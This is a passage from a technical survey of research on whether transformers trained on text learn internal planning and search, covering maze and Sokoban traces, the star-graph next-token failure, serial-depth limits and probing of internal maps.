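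In mazes, the networks trained on logs did much better than those trained on solutions alone when training examples were scarce, and their accuracy held up better as the mazes grew. They reproduced A-star's log, thousands of tokens long, without error for more than 90% of the test mazes. The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network with 45 million weights found the best solution to 90.8% of test puzzles after training on logs, and to 86.8% after training on solutions alone. A solution-only network with 757 million weights reached 92.2%, so a much larger network could make up for the lack of logs in training.

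Lehnert and colleagues then had the small network write 32 traces for each training puzzle, and trained it on the shortest one that ended in a best solution. After three rounds, the network, named Searchformer, found the best solution to 93.7% of test puzzles, with traces on average 26.8% shorter than A-star's. This last stage selects traces by their outcomes, and it worked because imitation had already produced a network whose traces were worth selecting from.

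Gandhi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Countdown. One network learned from the best solutions to 500,000 puzzles. The other learned from search traces that 12 simple programs produced for the same number of puzzles, and only 57% of those traces reached the target. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the first network solved about 26% and the second about 51%. Part of this gap comes from extra attempts, because the second network can try many combinations before it stops, while the first gives only one. Still, the second network learned to make those attempts from text in which nearly half the searches failed. After further training that rewarded success, it also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved.

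### Filling in the missing thoughts

Human text contains few traces as complete as these. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and try to reconstruct the missing thoughts. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each chunk. They then trained a small language model on the pages with these reconstructions inserted.

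On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model scored 25.4% after training on pages with the thoughts included. It scored 5.7% after training repeatedly on the same pages without them, and 11.2% after training on about 17 times as much original text. Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model that wrote the thoughts. But when GPT-4o-mini instead rewrote the pages with reasoning steps mixed into the text, the small model reached only 19.4%. In a second experiment, the small model trained briefly on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then wrote most of the thoughts itself and improved over three rounds.

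GPT-4o-mini had the finished text when it wrote each thought. Given the three-line Countdown solution, it could explain why two similar sums are useful, but it had no record of which combinations the player had tried and dropped. Its thoughts are therefore closer to justifications than search traces. They show that a model can fill in much of the ordinary reasoning that authors leave out, and that this helps another model learn. Ruan and colleagues did not test whether anyone can recover an author's search.

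### Does copying a trace mean running a search?

Searchformer's success suggests that the network finds its route by carrying out the search it writes down. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In one version, each maze came with its own A-star trace and route. In the other, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze was followed by the trace of an unrelated maze and then by its own correct route.

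A network trained only on routes solved 10% of new mazes without loops. A network trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. In another comparison, the networks learned from grids with randomly placed walls and were then tested on cave-like mazes, a type they had not seen. The network trained with correct traces solved 62.1% of these, and the one trained with swapped traces solved 95.4%. The networks trained with swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

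A network that writes out a search of a different maze cannot be getting its route from that search. Such a network did at least as well as the one trained on correct traces, so better results after training on traces are not evidence that a network executes the search it writes. Training on correct traces did not guarantee that a network would execute its search either. On mazes that needed longer searches than those in training, a network trained on correct traces solved 16.2%, and only about half of those solutions came with a valid trace.

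This leaves open where the routes come from. A network makes thousands of forward passes while it writes thousands of irrelevant tokens, and it could be working on the real maze in its activations, by internal search or by heuristics. Training on traces may also teach it general facts about mazes, such as which squares are next to each other. Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them brought it back up. They infer that traces help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct.

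Swapped traces don't work on every kind of problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried them on computer-generated school maths problems, in which the answer depends on a chain of other quantities. With swapped traces, their small networks solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with fifteen. With correct traces, they solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems. Networks that gave an answer without any working solved 24.7%, so the swapped traces didn't help on these longer problems. When each step needs the result of the one before, a network seems to need the correct results written out, much as the parity theorem would suggest.

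The right results don't have to form a readable argument, though. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled roughly the first fifth of every training trace, the networks still solved 98.5% of the fifteen-operation problems, although none of their traces passed a check. Similarly, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing every token except numbers and symbols from worked calculations had little effect on accuracy. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that such tokens store the state of a calculation between forward passes, whatever they mean to someone reading them as English. This explanation fits the maths problems better than the mazes, where the tokens of a swapped trace contain no information about the maze the network has to solve.

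Puduppully and colleagues also re-examined an apparent sign of planning. Networks trained on these maths problems calculate only the quantities that the question requires, as if they had worked out in advance which ones matter. But the traces they were trained on also included only those quantities. When the training traces calculated every quantity, the networks copied that instead. Their solutions were then free of unneeded steps in only 40% of fifteen-operation problems, and nearly all of those were problems in which every quantity was needed.

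Another test changed the question at the end of a problem. In training, the question had always been about the last quantity in the chain. When it was about an earlier one, a network trained on traces without unneeded steps sometimes continued towards the end of the chain, which Puduppully and colleagues take as a sign of habit. But they found these needless steps in fewer than 10% of correct answers, so the network adjusted to the new question most of the time. It may really have been selecting steps to some extent, but we can't tell from the written traces alone.

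### Methods and the capacity to invent them

Evolution gave people brains that can learn and can plan for situations their ancestors never met, rather than a stock of plans. Even if text preserved every step of every plan, it might pass on methods, such as long division or working backwards from a goal, without the capacity that invented them.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to have found an algorithm for learning during a person's life. (The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, come to less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) Karpathy agreed, but said that developers do not know how to rerun evolution but can imitate internet documents. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach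 a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. Patel objected that evolution supplies the means of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining seems to supply the knowledge itself.

Karpathy replied that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, builds small general algorithms, because such algorithms help predict the many patterns in internet text. His main example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies. He thinks models rely too much on what they remember and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

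In-context learning is good evidence against the claim that text can only pass on what its authors put into it. Nobody writes out an in-context learning algorithm for the model to copy. Training produces one because it improves prediction. But in-context learning works by continuing patterns, and Karpathy was unsure how it does this. He recalled research in which networks learned to fit a straight line to pairs of numbers in their input, apparently by something like gradient descent. The example shows that pretraining could build general learning procedures, but fitting a line doesn't require comparing possible futures, so it remains uncertain whether pretraining also builds internal search.

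Patel added that models seem most intelligent to him when they write that they made a mistake and are backing up. The maze experiments are a reason for caution about that impression, since a network can write out a search that does not affect its answer.

The objection also assumes that human planning comes mainly from an inborn capacity. On another view, much of it is socially learned. A teenager compares universities largely because everyone around her is doing it. She could hardly have learned to do this from the results, which arrive years later, too late for her brain to link them to what she did. People copy whoever is successful, so habits that happen to serve long-term goals spread through a culture over many generations. If this is right, a model that learns to plan by imitating text acquires the ability much as people do.

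The case for this view rests largely on introspection, and the view may be better at explaining when people plan than how they plan. The driver who hears that the bridge is shut may have learned from her parents to think before setting off, but she still has to work out for herself that the ring road will be jammed and the village route will not. A model could similarly learn from text to list its options before choosing, without being able to work out what each one would lead to.

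## Whether predicting a planner requires planning

Most text leaves out the options its author rejected, but a network in pretraining still has to predict the one the author chose. Suppose it learns from a diary kept by the woman who drives to work. On most days the words after "I took the" are "bridge road", and the network can predict them just from how often they have followed that phrase before. When the bridge is shut, the next words depend on where she is going and how long each other route would take.

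If her town has 40 roads that can each be open or shut, and she has 20 destinations, she could face about 22 trillion different situations. No diary covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so a network that predicts her well in new situations can't be looking the answers up. It has to compute them from something, and the obvious candidates are what she uses herself, namely her goal, the map and the likely result of each route. This is the main reason to think that predicting a planner requires planning. It applies only to the extent that the network is accurate on the unusual days, because a network that always answers "bridge road" may be right 95% of the time.

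### Yudkowsky on prediction

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it was computed from. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters, and it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with a computer can write the list by choosing each text first and then computing its hash. Someone predicting the list sees the hash first, so they would have to reverse the function to predict the text.

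Text often shows the results of planning before the reasons for them. A company report may announce a decision on page one and give the reasons on page ten, and a crime novelist who has already chosen the murderer can plant a clue in chapter two. Authors may spend days on a text, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in a fixed number of serial steps, which Yudkowsky puts loosely at 200.

He concludes that the task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do. His argument suggests that training rewards powerful internal computation, but it gives little support to the idea that a network inherits the human form of planning.

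Critics replied that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence about what a network will learn. One commenter described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but training would probably produce a player who ignores the message and picks at random, which still wins a third of the games. Similarly, a network predicting a list of hashes can spread its probability evenly over the likely continuations and lose very little overall. Yudkowsky has said that he was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never exceed human ability. His examples work against that view, but they don't show that a network will do the extra computation.

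### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training from human feedback, agreed that language models are predictors and that a good enough one would be much smarter than a human. He thought the training objective left open whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it.

He illustrated this with a news story. Suppose dockworkers are on strike, and someone wants to know whether they will be back at work by Friday. They could ask a model to predict the outcome directly, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. That person might work out how long the union can afford strike pay, notice that the fruit in the port will rot by Thursday, and conclude that the employers will give in.

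If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copied human steps. Those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason whether a person or the model writes them. If the direct forecast is better, the model knows or computes something that the human reasoning leaves out. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model picks up a lot of unspoken knowledge about how news stories turn out, but he thought copying human steps was the most useful approach for most valuable work. A model far beyond human level would hardly need the steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so he thought the question should be tested by experiment.

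Planning by predicting what a human would write is much easier for the network than planning in order to predict, which requires it to compare the options in its activations before it writes the next word. When the model plans by predicting a human, it can write down an option, then what that option would lead to, then another option, and each forward pass only has to produce a sensible next thought.

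Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that most gains in ability since GPT-4 have come from reasoning in text (chain of thought, or CoT) rather than from more reasoning in a single forward pass. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores low on Sudoku and a similar number puzzle called KenKen when it can't write out its reasoning. People often solve these puzzles by trying a number and backtracking if it fails. This evidence only partly supports Christiano, because developers have also used reinforcement learning to improve the written reasoning, so it no longer just imitates how people think.

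### How much fits in one forward pass

The fixed number of serial steps makes prediction harder, as Yudkowsky noted, but it may also prevent the network from planning. Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens at once but needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in one forward pass. Writing a token gets around this limit because the next forward pass can build on it.

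Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by the longest computation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps. For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂d + log₂S + 17)

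where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers a layer holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are there because a network can add up a long list of numbers in pairs, which halves the list at each step. A model with 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token and a text of about a million tokens could do about 9,300 simple operations in a row. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4.

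*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the known theoretical results. Nearly all of them show that transformers without written steps can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Under standard conjectures, these problems do not include deciding whether two points are connected in mazes of arbitrary size. With unlimited written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can.

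For mazes of a realistic size, the limit matters much less. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that 32 layers are enough to decide which points are connected in any maze of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. Once the network has recorded what lies within two steps of each point, it can combine those records to find what lies within four steps, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers in this construction, so the 48 extra layers allow 24 more doublings. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proved a similar result for a network that chooses its next move while looking for a path. With k layers (k ≥ 3), it can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, or 129 steps with ten layers.

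Doubling has to store a record for every point, which is possible when the whole maze is in the prompt but not in a game with 30 legal moves a turn, where ten turns can unfold in about 6 × 10¹⁴ ways. A player who can't represent all of these at once has to follow a few promising lines, and deciding which to follow next takes serial steps. The limit is therefore a stronger argument against deep search through a game or a proof than against finding a way through a small map.

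The proofs about depth also leave open whether training will find the right weights. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with path-finding problems in which a network had to give the first step without writing anything else. They trained each network on problems of a single depth and graded only the answer. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in its prompt, reached seven. Models trained to write out the steps solved 20-step problems after just 20 training updates.

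These figures may underestimate what pretraining can produce. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones. Human text also mixes two-step plans with twenty-step ones.

### What training rewards

Even when a network could work out a plan, a simpler method may reduce its error almost as much. Suppose a diary entry has 1,000 tokens and only one of them reveals which route the driver chose. A network relying on habit gives that token a probability of 50%, and a network that plans gives it 95%. Planning therefore reduces the error by about 0.9 bits over the whole entry, or less than a thousandth of a bit per token. Learning the author's favourite phrases might reduce it by a hundredth of a bit per token, or ten bits in total. The network will probably learn the phrases first. After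 that, planning would still reduce the remaining error by about 0.9 bits, and a large enough network may eventually learn to do it.

Training examples that are too hard can push a model toward shortcuts. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which points are connected in random graphs (sets of points joined by lines). The transformers were nearly perfect on graphs like those in training, but almost always made mistakes on graphs made of two separate chains. In a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues traced such failures to the shortcut of assuming that two points are connected if both have many lines.

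Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can trace connections over up to 3ᴸ steps, or nine for two layers. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the weights towards tracing connections, while training on deeper graphs pushes them towards the shortcut. When they removed the graphs that were too deep, standard transformers also learned to trace connections. If pretraining works similarly, proofs and plots that took people weeks to write may teach a network shortcuts, because the network can't work them out in one forward pass.

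*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished blog post, raises a separate objection, which is that gradient descent is bad at building loops. Search needs a loop because the system has to generate an option, evaluate it and repeat. A gene can build a neuron that fires millions of times, so one mutation can be enough to create a loop. A standard transformer uses each weight only once per forward pass. To evaluate ten options in turn, it would need ten copies of the evaluator in different layers, and a half-built set of copies might not help at all.

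The blogger stopped writing after finding research that seemed to refute the argument, in which transformers had learned something like gradient descent internally, but later decided that it did not, because the research used simplified one-layer networks and special problems. Other results are harder to dismiss. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes earlier work on transformers that had to find a path from the root of a branching tree to a goal. Internally, they worked backwards from the goal towards the root, layer by layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found the doubling method inside trained networks, although the networks, whatever their size, had trouble learning to search larger graphs.

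In both cases, gradient descent did build the repeated copies. This is probably easier when each added copy helps right away. A network with one copy of "look one step further" can solve the shortest problems, and with a second copy it can solve slightly longer ones. Training therefore gets feedback at every stage, like the thief whose lock clicks after each correct move.

A network's designers can also build in the loop. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs the same layers several times. In such a model, gradient descent has to find the repeated step only once.

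### One maze and four explanations

These arguments leave several possibilities for what a network learns from a planner. Take a maze of nine squares by nine with an entrance and an exit. A program has found the shortest route through thousands of such mazes, and a network has learned to predict the program's next step almost perfectly. It could have learned any of the following:

- **Stored routes.** The network recognises the maze and recalls the answer.
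- **Heuristics.** It follows rules such as heading for the exit, and following the wall when that fails.
- **An amortised policy.** It takes in the whole layout and outputs the step that the program would have chosen.
- **Internal search.** It works out where each possible step would lead and compares the results.

All four produce the same routes through familiar mazes, but they should behave differently when someone changes the maze, gives the network more computation or edits its activations.

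| | Stored routes | Heuristics | Amortised policy | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger maze | Fails | Works where the rules still hold | Gets worse as mazes grow beyond those in training | Works until computation runs out |
| Moved goal | Goes to the old exit | Turns towards the new exit but may get stuck | Works if exits varied in training | Works |
| Blocked path | Runs into the block | Finds a way round only if a rule happens to fit | Works if similar layouts were common | Finds another route if there is one |
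| Extra computation | No effect | No effect, unless the rule works by repetition | Little effect | Solves harder mazes |
| Causal intervention | Editing an internal map has no effect | Editing a cue the rule uses changes the step | Editing the internal map changes the step | Editing a represented future step, or its result, changes the choice |

Experiments on real networks show that no single test is decisive. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined a network that had learned from nine-by-nine mazes and could repeat its layers as often as needed. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every maze they tested, up to 99 by 99. It therefore passed the tests of size and extra computation, which looks like good evidence of search.

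But when the starting square had more than one opening, the network's accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes fell from 100% to 72%. It also failed on most mazes that contained loops. Its answers matched those of a simple method called dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. Dead-end filling blocks off every square that has only one way out, then repeats this until only the route remains. It never compares possible routes, and in a maze with a loop it leaves both ways around the loop open. The match wasn't perfect, because dead-end filling can handle extra openings at the start and the network often couldn't. Still, repeatedly applying a local rule can solve larger mazes and benefit from extra computation, as a search would.

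The test of a blocked path can mislead in the other direction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, then sometimes forced them to take a different turn. Without detours, a network trained on shortest routes produced a legal route to the destination on 99% of trips. This fell to 69% when random turns replaced 1% of its moves, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. A network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes on 74% of trips when three quarters of its moves were random. Training on shortest routes seems to have prepared the first network poorly for detours.

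The original study concluded that even the better network had an incoherent map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. A probe could read the taxi's position for 99.6% of the intersections. When they edited the network's encoded position to put the taxi beside its destination, the next move reached the destination in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The network made mistakes because its codes for thousands of intersections overlapped. On long trips far from the goal, the code for the true position weakened, and the network sometimes acted as if the taxi were somewhere else.

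Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", which encodes the direction of the destination. When they changed the encoded direction, the taxi followed it. Without the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. A driver can navigate much of Manhattan with a map of legal turns and a compass. But heading towards the goal is a heuristic that the network could follow without comparing routes, so an accurate internal map is not enough to show internal search.

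The same caution applies to experiments that alter a network's internal map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied transformers that had learned to solve small mazes, and found activity patterns representing individual corridors. Switching on the pattern for a corridor that wasn't in the maze could make the network change its route as if the corridor existed. This rules out stored routes, but it doesn't distinguish an amortised policy from a search, because both would use the map.

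To show that a network searches, researchers must intervene on its representation of a possible future. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports such an intervention on a network that plays Sokoban. When researchers changed the activity where a failed path hit a wall, the network stopped backing out of that path. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a language model as planning only if an internal representation of the planned word causes the model to write it.

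### Why the difference is a matter of degree

The four explanations have blurred edges, particularly the last three. Consider a network that chooses among the neighbouring squares by picking the one with the smallest value of

1 + h(n)

where the 1 is the step to square n and h(n) is an estimate of how far n is from the exit. If h is the straight-line distance, the network is using the heuristic of heading for the exit. If it learned h from thousands of solved mazes, so that the estimate takes account of the walls, it is an amortised policy. If it works out h afresh by following the corridors from n to the exit, it is searching.

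Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found a network of this in-between kind. They trained two-layer transformers on about a million shortest paths through graphs of up to ten points, and the transformers gave correct paths on new graphs 99.4% of the time. The first layer gives each line in the graph a position, so that lines close together in the graph have similar positions. The second layer then picks a next step whose position is close to the target's. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the transformers built up long routes from shorter ones, as standard algorithms do. Their hand-programmed version of the method was right 99.3% of the time.

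This network compares its options and chooses using an estimate of what remains, which is part of what a search does. But it looks only one step ahead and relies mostly on that estimate, which it learned to make in training. A network could also follow the corridors for three steps, or ten, and use a learned estimate from there. The better the estimate, the fewer steps it needs to follow, and with a perfect estimate one step is enough. AlphaGo Zero shifted in this direction during training, as its network learned to predict moves that had previously taken a search to find.

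Asking how many steps a network computes anew is therefore more informative than asking whether it searches at all. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to measure something similar while models wrote out their reasoning. Probes on the activations included the correct token in their top five guesses more than half the time, but only for the next two steps. They predicted further ahead mainly on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern, where a model can predict what it will write without comparing alternatives.

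The answer can also differ between problems for the same network. Its estimates may be so good on a layout that resembles thousands of training examples that search would change nothing, but nearly useless on a strange one. Tests for search therefore need problems unlike anything in training. Such problems are easy to create for a network trained only on nine-by-nine mazes, but much harder for one trained on most of the internet.

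## How training on finished plans can teach shortcuts

Researchers who train a small network from scratch control all of its training data, so they can test whether finished plans teach it to plan on a task that can only be solved by planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed such a task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A person could solve it in a minute with a pencil, but networks trained on thousands of correct solutions did no better than guessing.

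### A star with five arms

The task is like finding the way through a metro with one central station and five lines, each with four more stops. The network gets a shuffled list of the 20 links between neighbouring stations, then the central station and a destination at the end of one line. It has to write out the route. If the centre is station 12 and the destination is station 40, the answer might be

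12 → 31 → 7 → 88 → 40

The station numbers and the order of the links change in every example, so there is no fixed map to memorise.

Only the choice of 31 requires looking ahead. Five links leave station 12, and you can't tell from any one of them which line ends at 40. After that, each station has only one link leading outwards. The easiest way to find the first stop is to start at 40 and follow the links backwards through 88 and 7 to 31.

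During training, as in ordinary pretraining, the network predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in its input. When it predicts 7, its input already includes 31, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 31 and copy the other end. It can get 88 and 40 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

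Once the network has learned the trick, the later stations no longer produce any error for training to correct. A network that guesses evenly among the five lines has a remaining error of log₂5, about 2.3 bits, all of it on one token. To reduce this error, the network has to chain several look-ups, and a chain with one wrong look-up gives an answer no better than chance. As in the parity puzzle, being nearly right doesn't lower the error. If there are ten candidate operations for each look-up, a chain of three has 1,000 possible versions and a chain of ten has ten billion. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that after a network has perfected the trick, learning the right first step is at least as hard as learning parity.

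Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 examples until they reproduced the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new stars of the same shape. On stars with five arms, the networks found the right route about one time in five. This happened with a small transformer, with Mamba, which has a different architecture, and with GPT-2 large, which had been pretrained on web text. When the researchers started the answer with the first station of a wrong arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even though the destination was on another.

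This failure did not come from small copying errors adding up, since the demonstrations contain no mistakes and the network makes none after the first choice. The mathematical guarantee for behaviour cloning doesn't rule the failure out, because it assumes that training finds a network that fits the demonstrations as well as possible, and that there are enough demonstrations to distinguish a network that plans from one that has memorised the answers.

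### Changing what the network predicts

The simplest remedy is to have the networks write the route backwards, from the destination to the centre. Even small networks trained from scratch then did much better, because they could find each station with a single look-up from the one they had just written. The networks could therefore carry out the backward method, but they failed to discover it when the answers ran forwards.

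Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct earlier stations with blanks during training, so that the network had to predict the whole route at once. The networks usually couldn't fit even the training examples. On some of the easier stars, though, they did, and they also solved new problems. They learned the later stations first, which suggests they were working backwards.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change by training networks to predict, at each point, the next token and one or more of the tokens after it. On stars with two arms, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The networks still wrote one token at a time in the test, so the improvement came from what they had learned. The researchers also studied a simplified two-layer network on a very small star, where the extra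 token is the destination, which is already in the prompt. They proved that predicting it trains the first layer to find the destination in the list of links. The second layer can then pick out the station before it.

They also built a tree in which every station along the way has two onward links, so the copying trick never works. Networks given ordinary next-token training began to learn this task, and they improved with more data and larger size. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, so it must do more than block the trick. The gain varied on other tasks. On a logic puzzle that requires finding values that satisfy many conditions at once, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

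This remedy can also fail when the star has more arms. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that networks predicting four tokens failed on a star with five arms, while a network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved it perfectly. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that models trained to fill in blanks in any order also solve it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary training but inserted a later station into the text before the route, as a subgoal. A model trained this way could write its own subgoals, and it solved stars with two long arms.

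Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that next-token prediction can teach planning, or at least that claims it can't are greatly overstated. He gave his networks new examples throughout training, so they had nothing to memorise, and they still failed on the original task, even with two arms and nine stations. But they learned it when he hid some of the earlier stations at random, or when he listed each line's links in order of travel, mixed in with links from other lines. He attributes the difficulty to the star's simplicity, since it contains one difficult decision and no easier versions of that decision to practise on. When some stations are hidden, the network sometimes has to predict the third station without the second, which requires a shorter version of the same backward chain. None of the remedies he describes worked well on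 larger stars.

Ordinary text probably offers more practice, because it mixes short plans with long ones. People also often mention a subgoal before the steps towards it, as in "we had to reach the ferry by noon, so we took the coast road". The star task is therefore a poor guide to how often pretraining fails this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that fiction has the same problem. A novelist may choose a backstory because of the ending it makes possible, but a network that is given the backstory as input can learn to write a fitting ending without learning how to choose the backstory. Where researchers have looked inside language models, the effect of the training method seems fairly small. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that how much information a model holds about later tokens depends mainly on the task,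 and that multi-token training makes models only modestly less short-sighted.

### When the network has memorised the map

In all these experiments, the prompt contained a new map each time. A taxi driver, however, knows the map from memory, and a language model has similarly stored a great deal about streets, family trees and chemical reactions in its weights. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested planning from memory with a single star-shaped map of up to 50,000 stations.

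They trained a transformer on every link separately, in both directions, and on routes to three quarters of the destinations. They then tested it on the remaining destinations, to which it had never seen a route. With ordinary next-token training, it chose the correct first station with up to 100% accuracy on routes of up to ten steps. It succeeded even when its route training covered only the first station, which is the hard one to predict.

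A network represents each station as a list of numbers, and training had made these lists similar for stations on the same line. To choose a line, the network only needed to find which of the central station's neighbours had numbers closest to the destination's. This closeness is a learned estimate of how near each neighbour is to the destination, and it lets the network choose among thousands of lines without following any of them. The arrangement appeared even in networks trained only on single links, never on routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why it forms. A plain table of links would fit the single-link data just as well, and in a small test such a table formed after two training steps, while the arrangement took about 100.

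This result gives some support to the argument from copying, because the network learned which stations lie on the way to which destinations even though the fragments it learned from didn't contain that information. But it did so without search, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that the evidence so far comes from artificial tasks.

An earlier study found a limit on what networks can piece together. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, also used fixed maps, with 100 to 500 points connected in irregular ways. They trained transformers on complete routes, each preceded by its start and destination, and then asked for routes between new pairs. In a simplified one-layer network, they showed that the choice of the next point k, when the network is at point i and heading for point j, depends on a score:

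score(k) = M(i, k) + V(j, k)

M(i, k) is high if some training route went directly from i to k. V(j, k) is high if some training route to j included k after the starting point. Gradient descent keeps lowering the entries for combinations that never occurred. The network therefore learns which links appeared in the training routes and which destinations each point led to, but it doesn't work out any others.

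Suppose the training data include the routes A → B → C and C → D → E. Together, they contain every link needed to get from A to E. But B never appeared on a route to E, so V(E, B) is as low as it would be for a point in the wrong direction, and the network doesn't favour B. In tests, standard transformers were usually much less accurate on pairs that could be connected only by joining several pieces of training routes, even with six layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Training minimises error by matching the network's predictions to how often each step followed in the data, so giving probability to a correct but unseen connection increases the error.

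The network with the giant star did join links it had seen only separately. Two differences may explain this. It had practised every link in both directions, and the star's lines meet only at the centre, which makes them easier to keep apart than crossing routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also report success on some harder maps. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) examined the same question and found that the answer depends on the graph.

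### Training networks to search

If routes alone teach shortcuts, researchers can try to design training problems that only a search will solve. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did this with an endless supply of new graphs, on which the network had to give the next step towards a goal. A problem's look-ahead was the number of steps the network had to search to find the goal. In randomly drawn graphs this was usually one or two, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that needed more. The researchers then made every look-ahead equally common and removed patterns that simple rules could exploit. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these problems solved almost any graph of up to 41 points.

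This network had learned the doubling method. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but not longer ones. So with the right examples, next-token training can produce something close to a real search in a single forward pass.

The researchers repeated the training 14 times for each graph size, with different random starting weights, and the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reliably need less training. Training on written steps didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained networks to continue the trace of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Three layers were enough to learn this, but the networks again struggled as the graphs grew.

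Ma and Sojoudi later proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written traces and apply it to graphs it has never seen. The proof shows that such learning is possible in principle, but it relies on carefully arranged training examples and a network whose width grows with the number of points. It is therefore little evidence about whether ordinary training on ordinary text would produce the same result. The networks that performed poorly were also tiny compared with a commercial language model, and the researchers who trained them acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

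### Blocksworld in plain and disguised words

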